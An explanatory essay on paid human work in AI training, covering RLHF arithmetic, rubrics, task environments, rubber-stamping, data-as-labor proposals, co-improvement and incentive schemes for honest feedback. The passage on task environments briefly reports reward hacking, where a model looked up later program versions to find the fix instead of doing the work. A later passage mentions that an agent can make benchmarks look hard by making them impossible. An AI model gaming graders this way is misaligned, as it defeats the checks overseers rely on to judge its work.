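# Paid Human Roles in AI Improvement: Markets, Feedback Work and Oversight

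## How people are paid to improve AI models

AI developers pay people outside their research staff to judge what AI models produce, write better examples, and build exercises for models to practise on. The developers train the next version of a model on this material, collect judgments of that version's output, and train again. This cycle is the *improvement loop*, and the outsiders who contribute to it are *contributors*. Some of them compare chatbot replies for an hour in the evening. Others are doctors, engineers or lawyers. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) reports that recruiters were advertising that rate for attorneys in October 2026. Intermediary companies such as Mercor, Scale AI and Handshake recruit contributors and sell the results to developers. Hornstein and Weinberg's *Handshake, Mercor Revenue Surges on Demand for Human Contractors to Train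 AI* reports that Handshake alone takes in nearly $1 billion a year from this business.

Developers need this work because training a language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, starts with teaching it to predict the next word in a vast body of text. The resulting model can continue almost any passage, but a plausible continuation is often a poor answer. It may respond to a question with more questions, as Patel notes in *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (2025), because its training text contains lists of questions. Nobody knows how to write a formula for a helpful answer, so developers use human preferences instead, as Lambert explains in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025). This works partly because people find it much easier to tell a good answer from a bad one than to write a good one.

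### One judgment, from contributor to model

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model to produce outputs that people would probably prefer. Developers have since combined it with other methods, but an early version is the easiest to follow. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) describes how OpenAI built InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, with about 40 contractors it chose through a screening test. For each request, a contractor ranked between four and nine of the model's answers, which gave between six and 36 pairwise comparisons.

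Take a single comparison. A tenant asks how much notice a landlord must give, the model produces answers A and B, and the contributor picks B. The developer uses many such choices to fit a *reward model*, a second model that reads a request and an answer and returns a number, the reward r. The fit relies on a formula that the statisticians Bradley and Terry published in 1952:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

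Suppose the half-trained reward model gives A a score of 1.2 and B a score of 0.2. The gap is 1, so the formula puts the chance that a person prefers A at 1 / (1 + e⁻¹), or 73%, and leaves 27% for B. The contributor chose B. The training penalty is minus the logarithm of the probability assigned to the actual choice, here −ln(0.27), or about 1.3; had the contributor chosen A, it would have been about 0.3. To reduce the penalty, the fitting procedure raises B's score and lowers A's, each in proportion to the error of 0.73. With a step size of 0.5, the scores move to about 0.83 and 0.57, and the predicted chance that a person prefers A falls to 57%. (In a real reward model the step changes the network's internal weights, so the scores of similar answers move as well.)

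One contributor's vote rarely decides the result. If 100 contributors judge the same pair and 73 choose A, A's fitted score ends up about 1 higher than B's, even though 27 contributors chose B.

The developer then trains the language model against the reward model. The language model writes an answer, the reward model scores it, and the training procedure makes high-scoring answers more likely. A penalty holds the model near its starting point, so the quantity to maximise is

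r − β × log(new probability of the answer / original probability)

where β sets the strength of the penalty. Imagine that A and B are the only possible answers and that the model starts out giving each half the time. With a gap of 1 and β = 1, the best solution gives A 73% of the time, which matches the contributors' split. With β = 0.1 it gives A more than 99.99% of the time. A majority of less than three to one among contributors can therefore become near-unanimity in the model.

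A small workforce can have a large effect. Ouyang and colleagues used comparisons of answers to about 33,000 requests to help train InstructGPT. Evaluators preferred the answers of a version with 1.3 billion parameters (adjustable internal numbers) to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion.

The contractors' judgments are less solid, as any two contractors agreed about 73% of the time. The formula also uses only the difference between scores, so adding ten points to both changes nothing. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on the theory of deep learning, calls a reward model "a proxy trained from comparisons, not an absolute measurement device". If both answers about the tenant's notice are wrong, the contributor still picks the less bad one and the reward model still learns from the choice. Contributors also make predictable mistakes. *Deep Reinforcement Learning*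 (2026), another textbook, points out that they may reward a confident tone when the answer is wrong.

Contributors also do not choose the standards they apply. OpenAI prioritized helpfulness when it collected the training data for InstructGPT, then asked contractors to put truthfulness and harmlessness first when they scored the finished models. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that the procedure aligns the model with the stated preferences of a specific group, mostly the contractors and the researchers, rather than with human values at large. According to *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* (2023), companies do not always document how they decide on such instructions.

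### The other paid jobs

People are paid to do more than compare answers. On December 5, 2026, the job board AITraining.jobs listed 4,968 openings in 12 categories, some defined by task and others by field. Five jobs besides comparing answers are most relevant here.

The oldest form of this work is writing example answers. A contributor receives a request and writes the reply the model should have given, and the developer trains the model to predict that reply word by word. In InstructGPT, this step, called supervised fine-tuning, used about 13,000 requests and came before the step in which people compared the model's replies.

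Experts increasingly write *rubrics*, lists of criteria that a person or a model uses to grade an answer. A rubric for summarising a commercial lease might award four points for the correct rent-review date, three for flagging the tenant's right to leave early and two for plain language, and deduct five for any invented clause. A summary that gets the date right in plain language, but omits the right to leave early and invents a clause, scores 4 + 2 − 5 = 1. Developers buy rubrics because no objective test exists for the quality of a financial analysis or an advertisement, as 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* ("Their new job is teaching AI to replace them", 2026) explains. Another model usually does the grading, across thousands of attempts. The expert sets the criteria once, in advance, and may never see any of the answers that score well.

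Other contributors build tasks and practice environments. Barber and Denain, who interviewed 18 people in this field for the research group Epoch AI, describe an environment as the actions open to the model and the setting in which it acts, such as a working copy of a spreadsheet program. A task adds an instruction and a grader, for example "make a table of revenue by region" and a program that compares the result with a reference solution. Most tasks sell for $200 to $2,000. A model learns nothing from a task if all its attempts fail or all succeed, so buyers want a success rate of at least 2% or 3%, and a second person sometimes solves a task blind to prove that it is possible. The builder must also guard against *reward hacking*, in which a model earns the score without doing the work. In one coding exercise, a model could look up later versions of the program and find the fix there.

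In adversarial testing, or red-teaming, contributors try to make the model produce something false, dangerous or forbidden, and report what worked. *Mercor* (Kim, 2026), a research report on the company of that name, lists red-teaming among the tasks for which AI laboratories need thousands of experts.

The last job is auditing AI graders. Measuring how often a grader is wrong requires a set of cases with trustworthy answers. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) audited a fact-checking model at Google DeepMind by comparing its verdicts on 1,918 sentences with labels from high-quality human raters. Agreement was 87.7% overall but only 60.5% on the 280 sentences where the model was least confident, a weakness the overall figure alone would have hidden.

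### Two substitutes for human judgment

In *AI feedback*, a model compares the answers instead of a human contributor. It is given the request, the two answers and some written principles, and it outputs a preference, which the developer can use in the same Bradley-Terry fit. The best-known version is Anthropic's Constitutional AI. Lambert covers this method and notes that AI labels cost much less than human ones. People still write the principles and, if the developer pays for it, audit the model's judgments. Outsiders do not know what share of the preference data behind the latest models comes from AI rather than people.

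A *verifiable reward* comes from an automatic check. If the task is to multiply 17 by 24, a program compares the model's final answer with 408 and returns 1 or 0. For code, the program runs a set of tests. These checks are fast and inexpensive, and a confident tone doesn't affect the result, but they measure only what they were written to test. Lambert gives the example of a request for a short poem about a goldfish in which each sentence starts with the letter g. A few lines of code can check the letters but not the quality of the poem. Similarly, some programs that pass a set of tests are much better designed than others. Here too, the human work moves earlier, because somebody must choose the problem and decide what counts as passing.

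### Supplying data and overseeing

Jain and colleagues describe human and AI ratings as a signal for training, evaluating and monitoring models. Training requires data. Evaluation and monitoring are oversight, which means finding out whether a system is acceptable and being able to act if it isn't. The same job can serve both training and oversight, and the contributor's screen may look identical either way.

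Katya, a pseudonymous worker described in a 凤凰网 article, joined a Mercor project in which several hundred people wrote questions that a user might ask, ideal answers to them, and detailed criteria for what made an answer ideal. (The article appears to be a translation of Josh Dzieza's feature for The Verge. According to Longreads, Dzieza spoke with dozens of workers for the feature.) Each task took hours. Managers referred to the buyer only as "the client", and nobody told Katya whose model it was or what the project was for. The project paused two days after she started, and some days later a supervisor announced its cancellation.

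Katya supplied training data that may have been excellent, but she did not oversee the model. She could not see what it did afterwards, had no one to tell if it went wrong, and could not know whether anyone used her work. Lambert thinks buyers probably spend millions of dollars on preference data that never reaches a final model, and treats this as a normal cost of business. Companies further up the chain may also not know much about how their products are used. One founder told Barber and Denain that it would be "pretty hard to answer" how customers use the environments the company sells.

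A small change to the arrangement would have made it oversight. The developer could set aside a sample of answers from a finished model, pay contributors to look for serious errors, and commit to delaying release if they find more than a stated number. Contributors would do much the same work as before, but the errors they report could delay the release, and they would be able to see that effect.

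### Meaningful roles and rubber-stamping

A role is *meaningful* for oversight when the contributor can tell good output from bad, their judgment changes what the model learns or whether the developer releases it, and they can dissent without losing the work.

Each condition can fail while the other two hold. A contributor with real influence and a secure contract is of little use when judging a proof they cannot follow. Jain and colleagues warn that feedback then risks rewarding behaviour that only looks good. A skilled and secure contributor changes nothing if nobody uses their ratings. And a skilled contributor whose ratings do count has a reason to guess what the majority will say if disagreeing means losing assignments.

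Each condition also needs a different test. *Gold questions*, which are tasks with known answers mixed into ordinary work, measure the first. To test the second, a developer would have to reverse some judgments and see whether anything downstream changes. Testing the third requires employment records, to check whether contributors who correctly reject an output get as much work afterwards as those who approve.

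*Rubber-stamping* means approving outputs at about the same rate whether they are right or wrong. The definition compares the approval rates for right and wrong outputs because neither the overall approval rate nor overall accuracy is enough to identify it. For example, suppose two contributors each check 200 outputs, of which 180 are right and 20 are wrong. If one approves all 200 and the other approves 160 of the right outputs and none of the wrong ones, both are 90% accurate, but only the first is rubber-stamping.

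| | Right outputs approved | Wrong outputs approved | Correct decisions overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| First contributor | 171 of 180 (95%) | 19 of 20 (95%) | 86% |
| Second contributor | 171 of 180 (95%) | 4 of 20 (20%) | 93.5% |

The first contributor is rubber-stamping and still makes the correct decision 86% of the time, because most of the outputs were already right. As models improve and make fewer errors, the two contributors' overall scores move closer together, and a manager who watches only those scores will find it harder to tell them apart. The definition of rubber-stamping does not depend on motive, so a contributor who cannot spot the errors, is too rushed to look or is afraid to object can produce the results in the first row.

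### The question and the evidence

Technology executives often promise that there will always be "humans in the loop". The Axios article *"Humans in the loop" make AI work, for now* raised the possibility that the promise "could end up as just a placeholder". Developers may be able to build paid roles that meet all three conditions into the continuing improvement of AI, so that human judgment still steers it, or people may end up approving work they can no longer assess.

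Proposals for open markets show how their designers intend contributors to earn money by improving models. Incentive theory identifies payment rules under which honest, careful feedback pays better than guessing, provided that people respond to money as the theory assumes. Economic models describe how the value of human work changes as AI gets better and cheaper. The most direct evidence on whether raters notice errors comes from experiments in which researchers plant errors and count how many people find. Other experiments measure how often people approve wrong output when an AI system recommends it or when checking takes effort. Developers' records indicate where human judgment enters training, although the companies decide what to publish. Data on pay, demand and the length of jobs show what buyers value, which may or may not include a contributor's dissent. A few feedback platforms and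 public panels have tried to give outsiders a say, and some of these attempts failed. Data workers' accounts, read alongside the law that covers these workers, are the best guide to what happens to those who disagree.

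## Proposals for markets that pay people to improve AI

Since the 1980s, a handful of researchers have proposed ways for the public to earn money by making software, and later AI, more capable. Nobody has built these markets at the scale their designers intended, so we can't learn from the proposals how contributors would behave in them. The proposals do show what a designer has to assume, including who decides whether a contribution is good.

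### A market of programs

Miller and Drexler's *Markets and Computation* (1988) presents an early and unusually complete design for "agoric" systems (from the Greek word for a marketplace), in which pieces of software called objects buy services from one another. An object can be a short routine or a large database, as long as other software cannot read or alter its contents and can reach it only by sending messages.

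An ordinary operating system allocates memory and processor time by fixed rules. In an agoric system, the owners of the machines charge objects for both. Each object passes its costs on to whoever uses it and can add a royalty for its author, and the user at the end of the chain pays the total. Suppose an engineer pays to have a program check a bridge design. The program uses 3 cents of processor time and calls another author's stress calculator, which uses 2 cents of processor time and adds a 1-cent royalty. If the first program adds a 2-cent royalty, the engineer pays 8 cents, of which 5 go to the owners of the machines and 3 to the two authors.

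Objects also pay rent for memory. An object that relies on another pays it a retainer, which covers the rent. The system deletes objects that can no longer pay. Processor time goes to the highest bidder in an auction. Programs can use the resulting prices to make trade-offs. If a result costs 2 cents to recompute and ten requests for it arrive every hour, it is worth storing whenever storage costs less than 20 cents an hour.

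Miller and Drexler thought that charging for each use would also fix a problem with selling software by the copy. Someone who builds a simple program out of five sophisticated ones has to charge at least the sum of the five licence fees, even to a customer who will run it only twice. If software were charged by use, that customer would pay for two runs, and people who write small, reusable components would earn something from them.

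People take part in this market as authors, who earn the royalties, and as customers, whose spending decides which objects survive. Miller and Drexler write that objects can also hire humans to solve problems that need human knowledge or insight, once the objects are "competent to judge success". They also expected the market to speed up AI, because the knowledge that AI needs is scattered across society and royalties would give people a reason to put it into software. An expert would sell a service based on what she knows and keep the knowledge itself private for a time. But Miller and Drexler expected the knowledge to spread eventually and competition to push the price of the service down towards the cost of computing it, so the expert's royalties would be temporary even if the market worked as planned.

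Miller and Drexler argued that market participants do not need to be very intelligent. They accepted that human markets could not show this, because people are intelligent and most software objects are not. They relied instead on laboratory auctions in which people traded abstract tokens and could communicate only through bids and acceptances. The traders knew nothing about each other's preferences, but prices still converged quickly on the level that economic theory considers optimal. Spencer Star got similar efficiency from software traders that followed simple rules. An object too simple even for that could leave pricing and negotiation to a more sophisticated agent.

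This is decent evidence that simple programs can trade, but much weaker evidence that they or their customers can tell good work from bad, because a token has no hidden defects. Miller and Drexler relied on reputation to address quality. A rating service would buy from providers anonymously, as a restaurant critic does, and sell its findings. They limited this to services whose "correctness and quality" a buyer can judge. The design has no remedy for customers who reward sound and faulty bridge calculations alike because they cannot tell them apart.

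Miller and Drexler gave three reasons why nobody had built such a system by 1988. Better programming tools had let small, trusting teams manage ever larger programs, so there was no urgent need for a market. In small systems, the overhead of accounting and negotiation would exceed the savings. Academics, who ran much of the early network, already rewarded useful software with reputation. Miller and Drexler expected these obstacles to shrink as systems grew.

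Systems did grow, and programmers looking back have suggested other explanations. Computing became so cheap that it made little sense to spend expensive programming time on saving it. Most software was also not secure enough to handle money. A third explanation is monopoly. The only object that holds a particular table of data can overcharge every program that needs it, so a sensible programmer merges the table with those programs. The merged program is then a monopolist too, which gives programmers a reason to merge it with the programs that buy from it, and so on until there is little market left. Miller and Drexler partly anticipated this. They cited the economist Ronald Coase, who argued that firms exist because giving instructions is often cheaper than negotiating, and they expected computational "firms" to form in the same way. Cloud companies now rent out processing and storage by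 use, and some networks pay for AI work in tokens, but fine-grained trade between the parts of a program remains rare.

### Data as labor

Thirty years later, economists and computer scientists started instead with people who were already contributing without being paid. *Should We Treat Data as Labor?* (Arrieta-Ibarra, Goff and colleagues, 2018) took up an idea that one of them, Jaron Lanier, had put forward in a 2013 book. People who correct an online translation or tag a friend in a photograph produce material that companies use to train AI, and in return they get free services. The paper argues that this is a poor form of barter, because someone who contributes a lot of excellent data gets the same free service as someone who contributes almost nothing.

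Arrieta-Ibarra and colleagues contrast two attitudes to data. Under "data as capital", data are a by-product of consumption and belong to the company that collects them. Under "data as labor", data belong to the people who produce them, and payment encourages them to produce more and better data. The argument is about both fairness and quality. They complain that AI companies send labeling work to people who lack the context to do it well, or coax free answers out of people who have that context, when they could pay the people who have it.

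Their explanation for the missing wages is *monopsony*, a market with one dominant buyer. Such a buyer can cut pay without losing many suppliers. If e is the elasticity of supply (the percentage by which supply falls when pay falls by 1%), the textbook result for a single buyer paying a single wage is

wage = value of the work to the buyer × e / (1 + e)

Workers get 83% of the value of the last unit of work when the elasticity is 5, and a third when it is 0.5. Arrieta-Ibarra and colleagues cite research that varied pay at random on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, and found elasticities "well below unity". They estimated still lower figures for a Microsoft scheme that gave loyalty points for searches. Both studies, which were still in progress at the time, suggest that online workers and users are easy to underpay, but they do not show what a competitive market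 would pay for a photo tag.

One proposal would base pay on marginal value, meaning the difference that a piece of data makes to a model's predictions. Its proponents were working on ways to measure this at Microsoft. Even a perfect measurement would give odd results in some cases. Suppose two translators each supply the same correction, which is worth $100 to the company. Removing either one changes nothing, because the other remains, so each has a marginal value of zero. A method from cooperative game theory instead averages each translator's marginal value over the orders in which the two could have arrived, which gives each of them $50. A harder problem is that somebody has to choose the test used to measure the model's improvement. If the company chooses it, corrections that lower the model's score have negative value, even when the contributor is right and the test is wrong.

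No single user can bargain over any of this, so the proposal relies on data unions. In an extract from their book *Radical Markets*, Posner and Weyl describe how these unions would negotiate pay, certify the quality of members' data and help members develop their careers. In a strike, members might stop using Facebook for a day. If they logged in through the union's own platform, the union could instead shut off access until the company agreed to terms. Facebook would lose data and advertising revenue at the same time, as if striking car workers could also stop people buying cars. Posner and Weyl admit that the unions could abuse their power, but think the gains would outweigh the harm.

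Lanier and Weyl write in *Should we treat data as labor?* that regulators would have to consider how a "minimum data wage" could apply to work that people enjoy. Lanier has also proposed "Mediators of Individual Data", intermediaries that would negotiate and collect payments so that people would not face thousands of tiny decisions. *Paying for Data* (2019), a post on the economics blog Digitopoly, questions how these intermediaries would come about.

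A strike by users would put more pressure on a social network than on the developer of a language model, because the network depends on their continued activity, while a model already trained on their writing keeps working without them. Contributors who produce new comparisons or rubrics have more leverage because they can withhold the next batch. But Posner and Weyl describe data labor as an international market that borders barely affect, which makes these contributors easier to replace.

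These unions would mostly bargain over money. Some later designs would also let members influence how their data is used. *Data Unions*, a note in the California Law Review, proposes democratically elected organizations that negotiate which uses of data to allow. Noema's *A View Of The Future Of Our Data* imagines a future in which members control their data coalitions by voting and can leave for a rival. The power to refuse a use of their data is closer to oversight than a wage is, but it doesn't help members find out whether a model trained on that data gives good answers.

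Critics doubt that wages are the right tool. An essay in Phenomenal World (2020) objects that data affect whole populations, while property and wage claims belong to individuals. If enough people sell their medical records, an insurer can predict a lot about neighbors who never agreed to this and weren't paid. The essay adds that wage relations can themselves be exploitative. Lanier and Weyl also both worked for Microsoft, a competitor of the companies they criticized, and their paper says Microsoft might benefit if users thought of themselves as producers. Google and Facebook depended more on free data and had more to lose. Microsoft's interest in the argument doesn't make it wrong.

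Lanier has since applied the idea to large AI models. In his recorded talk *Data Dignity and the Inversion of AI* (UCTV, 2023), he proposes treating a model as a collaboration among the people whose work went into it, and explaining each output by calculating which inputs influenced it most. People could then be paid even when their work reaches the user, in Lanier's words, "filtered and recombined through big models" (quoted in NAB Amplify). Developers now carry out some of the 2018 program without unions or influence calculations by paying experts for what they know, though usually by the hour or the task.

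### What the training text would cost

*The Most Expensive Part of an LLM should be its Training Data* (Kandpal and Raffel, 2025) estimates what it would cost to pay people to write from scratch the text used to train each of 64 language models released between 2016 and 2024. The estimates are generally 10 to 1,000 times the cost of training the model, and about 6,000 times for DeepSeek-V3.

Besides the size of the dataset, the calculation uses only an assumed writing speed of 30 words a minute and an assumed wage of $3.85 an hour, the median of the minimum wages in 167 countries. At that speed and wage, writing costs about $2.14 per thousand words, which comes to $150 for a 70,000-word novel and about $2.1 billion for a trillion words. Kandpal and Raffel chose assumptions that keep the estimate low so that nobody could accuse them of inflating it. At 30 words a minute, a writer has almost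 no time to think. Their method puts the cost of the Encyclopaedia Britannica at $85,560, whereas the 15th edition cost $32 million before printing.

The low wage makes this a conservative estimate of what it would cost to have people retype the internet. It does not establish what the text is worth to a developer, or what anyone owes its writers. Many of those writers have already earned a salary for the text, or wrote it for reasons other than money, such as arguing online. Several developers can train on the same text, so they would not each need to pay for a fresh copy. The method also ignores quality, so a page of spam counts as much as a page from a textbook.

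The estimate also holds the amount of text fixed, although a developer who had to pay for text would surely buy less. Kandpal and Raffel cite research finding that a model can train on the same text four times with little loss of quality. A developer might then need only a quarter as many different words, which would lower the range to 2.5 to 250 times the cost of training. Writers would still be the largest expense, but the estimate depends heavily on the assumption that developers would use as much text as they do when it is free.

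Few developers could pay this bill up front. Of the ten companies that Kandpal and Raffel examined, eight would have to spend more than a tenth of their annual revenue on the text, by the paper's estimates, and three would have to spend more than all of it. Kandpal and Raffel therefore suggest research into royalties, which would give contributors a share of what the model earns. If a model earned $10 billion a year and a tenth of that went to the people who wrote 5 trillion words of its training text, each thousand words would bring in 20 cents a year, and a 70,000-word novel would earn its author $14. That might be fair, but hardly anyone could live on it. Royalties weighted by each text's influence on the model would pay some writers much more, but most web pages don't name their author in machine-readable form, and Kandpal and Raffel consider many existing methods of measuring influence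 impractical for models this large.

They also record the main arguments against paying. A programmer who learns something from a blog post and gets a raise owes the blogger nothing, and perhaps a company whose model learns from the post owes nothing either. Courts have not settled that question. Compulsory payment could also leave AI development to the few companies that can afford it.

For oversight, what the money pays for matters more than the amount. Kandpal and Raffel put a price on the text used to train models to predict the next word. The people who wrote that text finished before the model existed, so they could not have judged its answers. They could be paid the full estimate and still have no influence over what the model learns next or whether the developer releases it.

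### Co-improvement

In the most recent proposal, *AI & Human Co-Improvement for Safer Co-Superintelligence*, Weston and Foerster (2025) of FAIR, Meta's AI research laboratory, argue that developers should stop aiming for AI that improves itself and build AI that does research together with people. In self-improvement, as they describe it, humans build the first system and it then improves alone. In co-improvement, humans and AI continue to choose problems, build benchmarks, design experiments and analyze errors together, and both get better at the work. Humans and AI would also write the AI's values together.

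AI became good at coding because developers wrote coding tests and trained models to pass them. Weston and Foerster want the same effort to go into research collaboration between people and AI, starting with benchmarks that measure it. They expect collaboration to be faster than full automation for now, because people and AI are still good at different things, and because human researchers have so far hit many dead ends on the way to big advances, which a capable AI partner could shorten. They also expect it to be safer, because people can steer at every step.

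Weston and Foerster's proposal has large gaps as a plan for paying contributors. They set no prices, and they mainly have in mind researchers like themselves. The closest they come to describing a role for the public is a line about groups of people and AI that pool viewpoints and structure debates. They also expect successful co-improvement to end in a superintelligent system that can improve itself, yet they want humans to remain a "necessary" part of every kind of decision. Such a system wouldn't need people to improve it, so at that point somebody would have to decide to keep them involved.

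Jeff Clune, a co-founder of Recursive Superintelligence, argues for the other side in *Why I work on self-improving AI despite the risks*. He gives three reasons: superintelligent AI could cure diseases and create abundance, somebody will build self-improving AI anyway, and the same techniques can make AI safer. Weston and Foerster also hope for superintelligence and its benefits, so the first reason does little to settle the disagreement. The third bears directly on paid human work. Clune points to methods that automatically search for a model's weaknesses, including one that generates hostile prompts, which red-teamers are paid to do.

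Clune's second reason, that self-improving AI is inevitable, resembles a doubt raised in the best-known reply to Weston and Foerster. In *Import AI 437*, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark called co-improvement a sensible goal that may be hard to achieve, and wondered whether the pair were "just grasping for a world that is unlikely to exist".

Weston's own laboratory has produced some evidence on whether people still help. In *Aligning Autoresearch*, Li, Jin and colleagues (2026) asked an AI agent to create benchmarks for other AI agents. The agent wrote ten tasks and revised them over ten rounds, using the scores of the models that attempted them. An agent can easily make tasks hard by making them impossible, so AI judges also checked each version for validity. The researchers varied how much direction a person gave at the start. They then tested Claude Opus 5, a strong model that had not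 been used in the process, on the best version from each run. A lower score means a harder benchmark.

| Human direction | Subject of the benchmark | Claude Opus 5's score |
|---|---|---|
| None | Chosen by the agent | 98.0 |
| One sentence | Whether a reply answers a reviewer's criticism | 83.1 |
| Detailed instructions and chosen sources | Whether a reply answers a reviewer's criticism | 65.9 |
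| One sentence | Avoiding research ideas that have already failed | 90.7 |
| Detailed instructions and chosen sources | Avoiding research ideas that have already failed | 84.4 |

Without help, the agent produced a test that was almost useless for evaluating a strong model. Detailed direction helped in both subjects, but much more in one. The top row comes from a single run in which the agent chose its own subject, so part of the gap may be due to the subject rather than the lack of help. A third experiment avoids this problem. Li and colleagues let a project run for five rounds, then split it into two versions with the same subject and sources. The version that received further human guidance ended with the harder benchmark.

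The useful human contribution here was a careful specification and a reading list, similar to what experts already sell when they write rubrics and tasks. Li and colleagues expect the advantage to change as models improve. They also train agents to work with people by using simulated humans for practice, so even skill at collaborating may not create much paid work.

### Whether competition would remove people

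The main objection to co-improvement is that a company will drop its human partners as soon as they slow it down, because its rivals will. This pressure grows as AI speeds up the rest of the work. If a research cycle takes nine days of coding and experiments and one day of human review, a company that abolishes the review works about 11% faster. If AI cuts the nine days to 0.9 and the review still takes one day, abolishing the review shortens the cycle from 1.9 days to 0.9, which more than doubles the company's speed.

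The example assumes that a competitor loses nothing by skipping review, and that machine work speeds up without limit. Either assumption can be wrong. Transformer's *The fuse is lit on the intelligence explosion* notes that experts disagree widely about how much faster fully automated AI research would be, partly because computing power could be the bottleneck. If a laboratory spends most of the cycle waiting for chips, people can review one experiment while the next one runs, so review adds very little time.

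Whether people add something depends on the task. They have lost much of their advantage where a program can score the result. *Import AI 468* (Clark, 2026) tracks PostTrainBench, a test in which an AI system has to improve another model without help. The best score rose from 9.9% in September 2025 to 44.7% in August 2026, against a human baseline of 51.1%. On a version of the test that allowed far more computing time, an AI system beat the human baseline. A company will struggle to justify, on grounds of speed, keeping people involved in every step of such work. Designing a good benchmark is more open-ended, and Li and colleagues found that a person's direction still improved the result, which gives competing companies a reason to pay for that direction.

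It gives much less reason to keep people who can refuse. Clark also summarizes *Racing to Ruin*, in which researchers at MIT and Columbia mathematically model two companies whose work on a technology could cause a disaster that wipes out both. When the companies can monitor each other well, each would like to stop, but only after confirming that its rival has stopped. If trust is low, they race until the disaster happens. With moderate trust, they may stop at once or race to the end, and better monitoring can at first make things worse because it makes waiting for the other to stop more attractive. High trust makes an endless race between two rational companies unlikely.

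The model is about halting development completely, a much greater sacrifice than a day of review. But a company that lets outside contributors delay a release faces a smaller version of the same choice, since the delay hurts the company and helps its rival. Under co-improvement, competition can be relied on to protect a contributor whose specification makes a better benchmark, but one whose objection holds up a launch would need protection from a contract, a law or an agreement between rivals.

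## Incentive theory: paying for honest and careful feedback

A company that buys the judgment "B is better" cannot see whether the contributor spent ten minutes on it or two seconds. The company often does not know the right answer either, which is why it asked. Economists call this a principal-agent problem, in which one party pays another for effort it cannot observe. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) applies the standard model to people who compare AI answers. The contributor chooses how accurately to work, each further gain in accuracy takes more effort than the last, and the company can influence that choice only through the contract.

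Theorists have designed several payment rules that make careful, honest work the most profitable choice. Most of the results below are theorems about idealised contributors, and researchers have done much less testing on real ones.

### Gold questions

Buyers can tie pay to gold questions, whose answers they already know. Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, analyse a simple contract of this kind:

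1. The buyer mixes n gold questions into the ordinary work.
2. The buyer estimates from the answers to these questions how carefully the contributor worked.
3. The contributor receives a base payment, plus a bonus if the estimate is above a passing mark.

Suppose the buyer hides 20 yes-or-no gold questions and pays a $10 bonus for at least 14 correct answers. A careful contributor who is right 75% of the time has a 79% chance of passing, and one who guesses has a 6% chance. Careful work raises the expected bonus from $0.58 to $7.86, so it is worthwhile for a contributor who would accept less than $7.28 for the extra effort.

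The gold questions need clear answers, because when thoughtful people split evenly on a question, the buyer can't tell a careful answer from a guess. They must also resemble the rest of the work, or contributors will save their effort for the gold questions. Even then, a contributor who is sure to pass has a reason to ease off. If effort were fixed, the variance in who passes would fall exponentially as the buyer added gold questions. Liu and colleagues prove that it falls only in proportion to 1/√(n log n), where n is the number of gold questions, because contributors adjust their effort towards the passing mark. Increasing the number of gold questions from 25 to 100 cuts the variance by a little more than half.

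They also tested gold questions on 90 annotators from Prolific, a site that recruits people for paid research. Annotators who answered every gold question correctly were more accurate on the rest of their work than those who missed at least one. This gap was wider than the one found with the obvious attention checks common in surveys, such as "Please select the first option". The result is evidence that gold questions can identify careful people, but weaker evidence that a bonus makes people careful.

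A buyer without known answers to check feedback against can sometimes use a known difference in quality between two models instead. *Users as Annotators* (2025) proposes showing users one answer from a strong model and one from a weaker model, then giving more weight to users who tend to prefer the stronger model's answers.

### Agreement and peer prediction

The buyer can also compare contributors with one another. The crudest rule pays each contributor in proportion to

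agreement = questions on which two contributors gave the same answer / questions that both answered

averaged over the other contributors. Take two careful raters who are each right 75% of the time on yes-or-no questions, with independent errors. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, which happens 0.75² + 0.25² = 62.5% of the time. Two raters who always say yes agree 100% of the time without reading anything. The rule also penalises an honest rater who expects to be in the minority.

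Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser introduced *peer prediction* in 2005. Their method treats a contributor's answer as evidence about what another contributor, the peer, will say, and pays according to how good the resulting forecast is. The buyer must know in advance how common each answer is and how accurate the raters are. One version pays

payment = $1 + ln P(peer's answer, given the contributor's answer)

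If yes and no are equally common and raters are right 75% of the time, a rater who sees a yes should expect an honest peer to say yes 62.5% of the time. Reporting yes earns $0.53 if the peer says yes and $0.02 if the peer says no, or $0.34 on average. Reporting no earns $0.21 on average. Honesty is therefore an *equilibrium*, meaning that no rater can gain by being the only one to change strategy.

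Honest reporting is not the only equilibrium, however. If both raters always say yes, each earns $0.53 every time. *Theorist Toolbox* (2026), a paper on using AI for research in economic theory, notes that uninformative equilibria can pay at least as well as the honest one. It adds that the method also fails if a contributor's observation carries no information about the peer's.

Dasgupta and Ghosh (2013), in *Crowdsourced Judgement Elicitation with Endogenous Proficiency*, found a way to remove the profit from always saying yes. They subtract the agreement that two raters would reach by chance:

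R = A − B, where B = f × g + (1 − f) × (1 − g)

A is 1 if the raters agree on a question and 0 if they don't. The terms f and g are the two raters' shares of yes answers on other questions. Two raters who always say yes get 1 − 1 = 0, and two who toss coins get 0 on average. The careful pair averages 0.625 − 0.5 = 0.125.

Dasgupta and Ghosh prove that full effort and honest reporting form an equilibrium, and that no other equilibrium pays any rater more. The buyer does not need to know how accurate each rater is. The proof assumes that raters cannot collude, and that a rater who makes no effort is no more accurate than a coin toss.

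The reward also shrinks when one answer is nearly always right. Suppose raters are checking a strong model's output, and "yes, this is correct" is the right answer 99% of the time. The same careful pair now earns about 0.005 per question, so the buyer has to multiply its payments by about 25 to offer the same reward for care.

### The Bayesian truth serum

Some questions have no objectively right answer, and an honest minority opinion is worth knowing about. Prelec (2004), in *A Bayesian truth serum for subjective data*, proposed asking each person for two things: their own answer, and a prediction of how many people will give each answer. The score of someone who gives answer k is

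ln(x_k / y_k) + α × Σ x_j ln(p_j / x_j)

Here x_j is the share of people who gave answer j, y_k is the geometric mean of people's predictions for answer k, p_j is this person's prediction for answer j, and α is a positive weight. The first part rewards answers that are more common than people predicted, and the second rewards accurate predictions.

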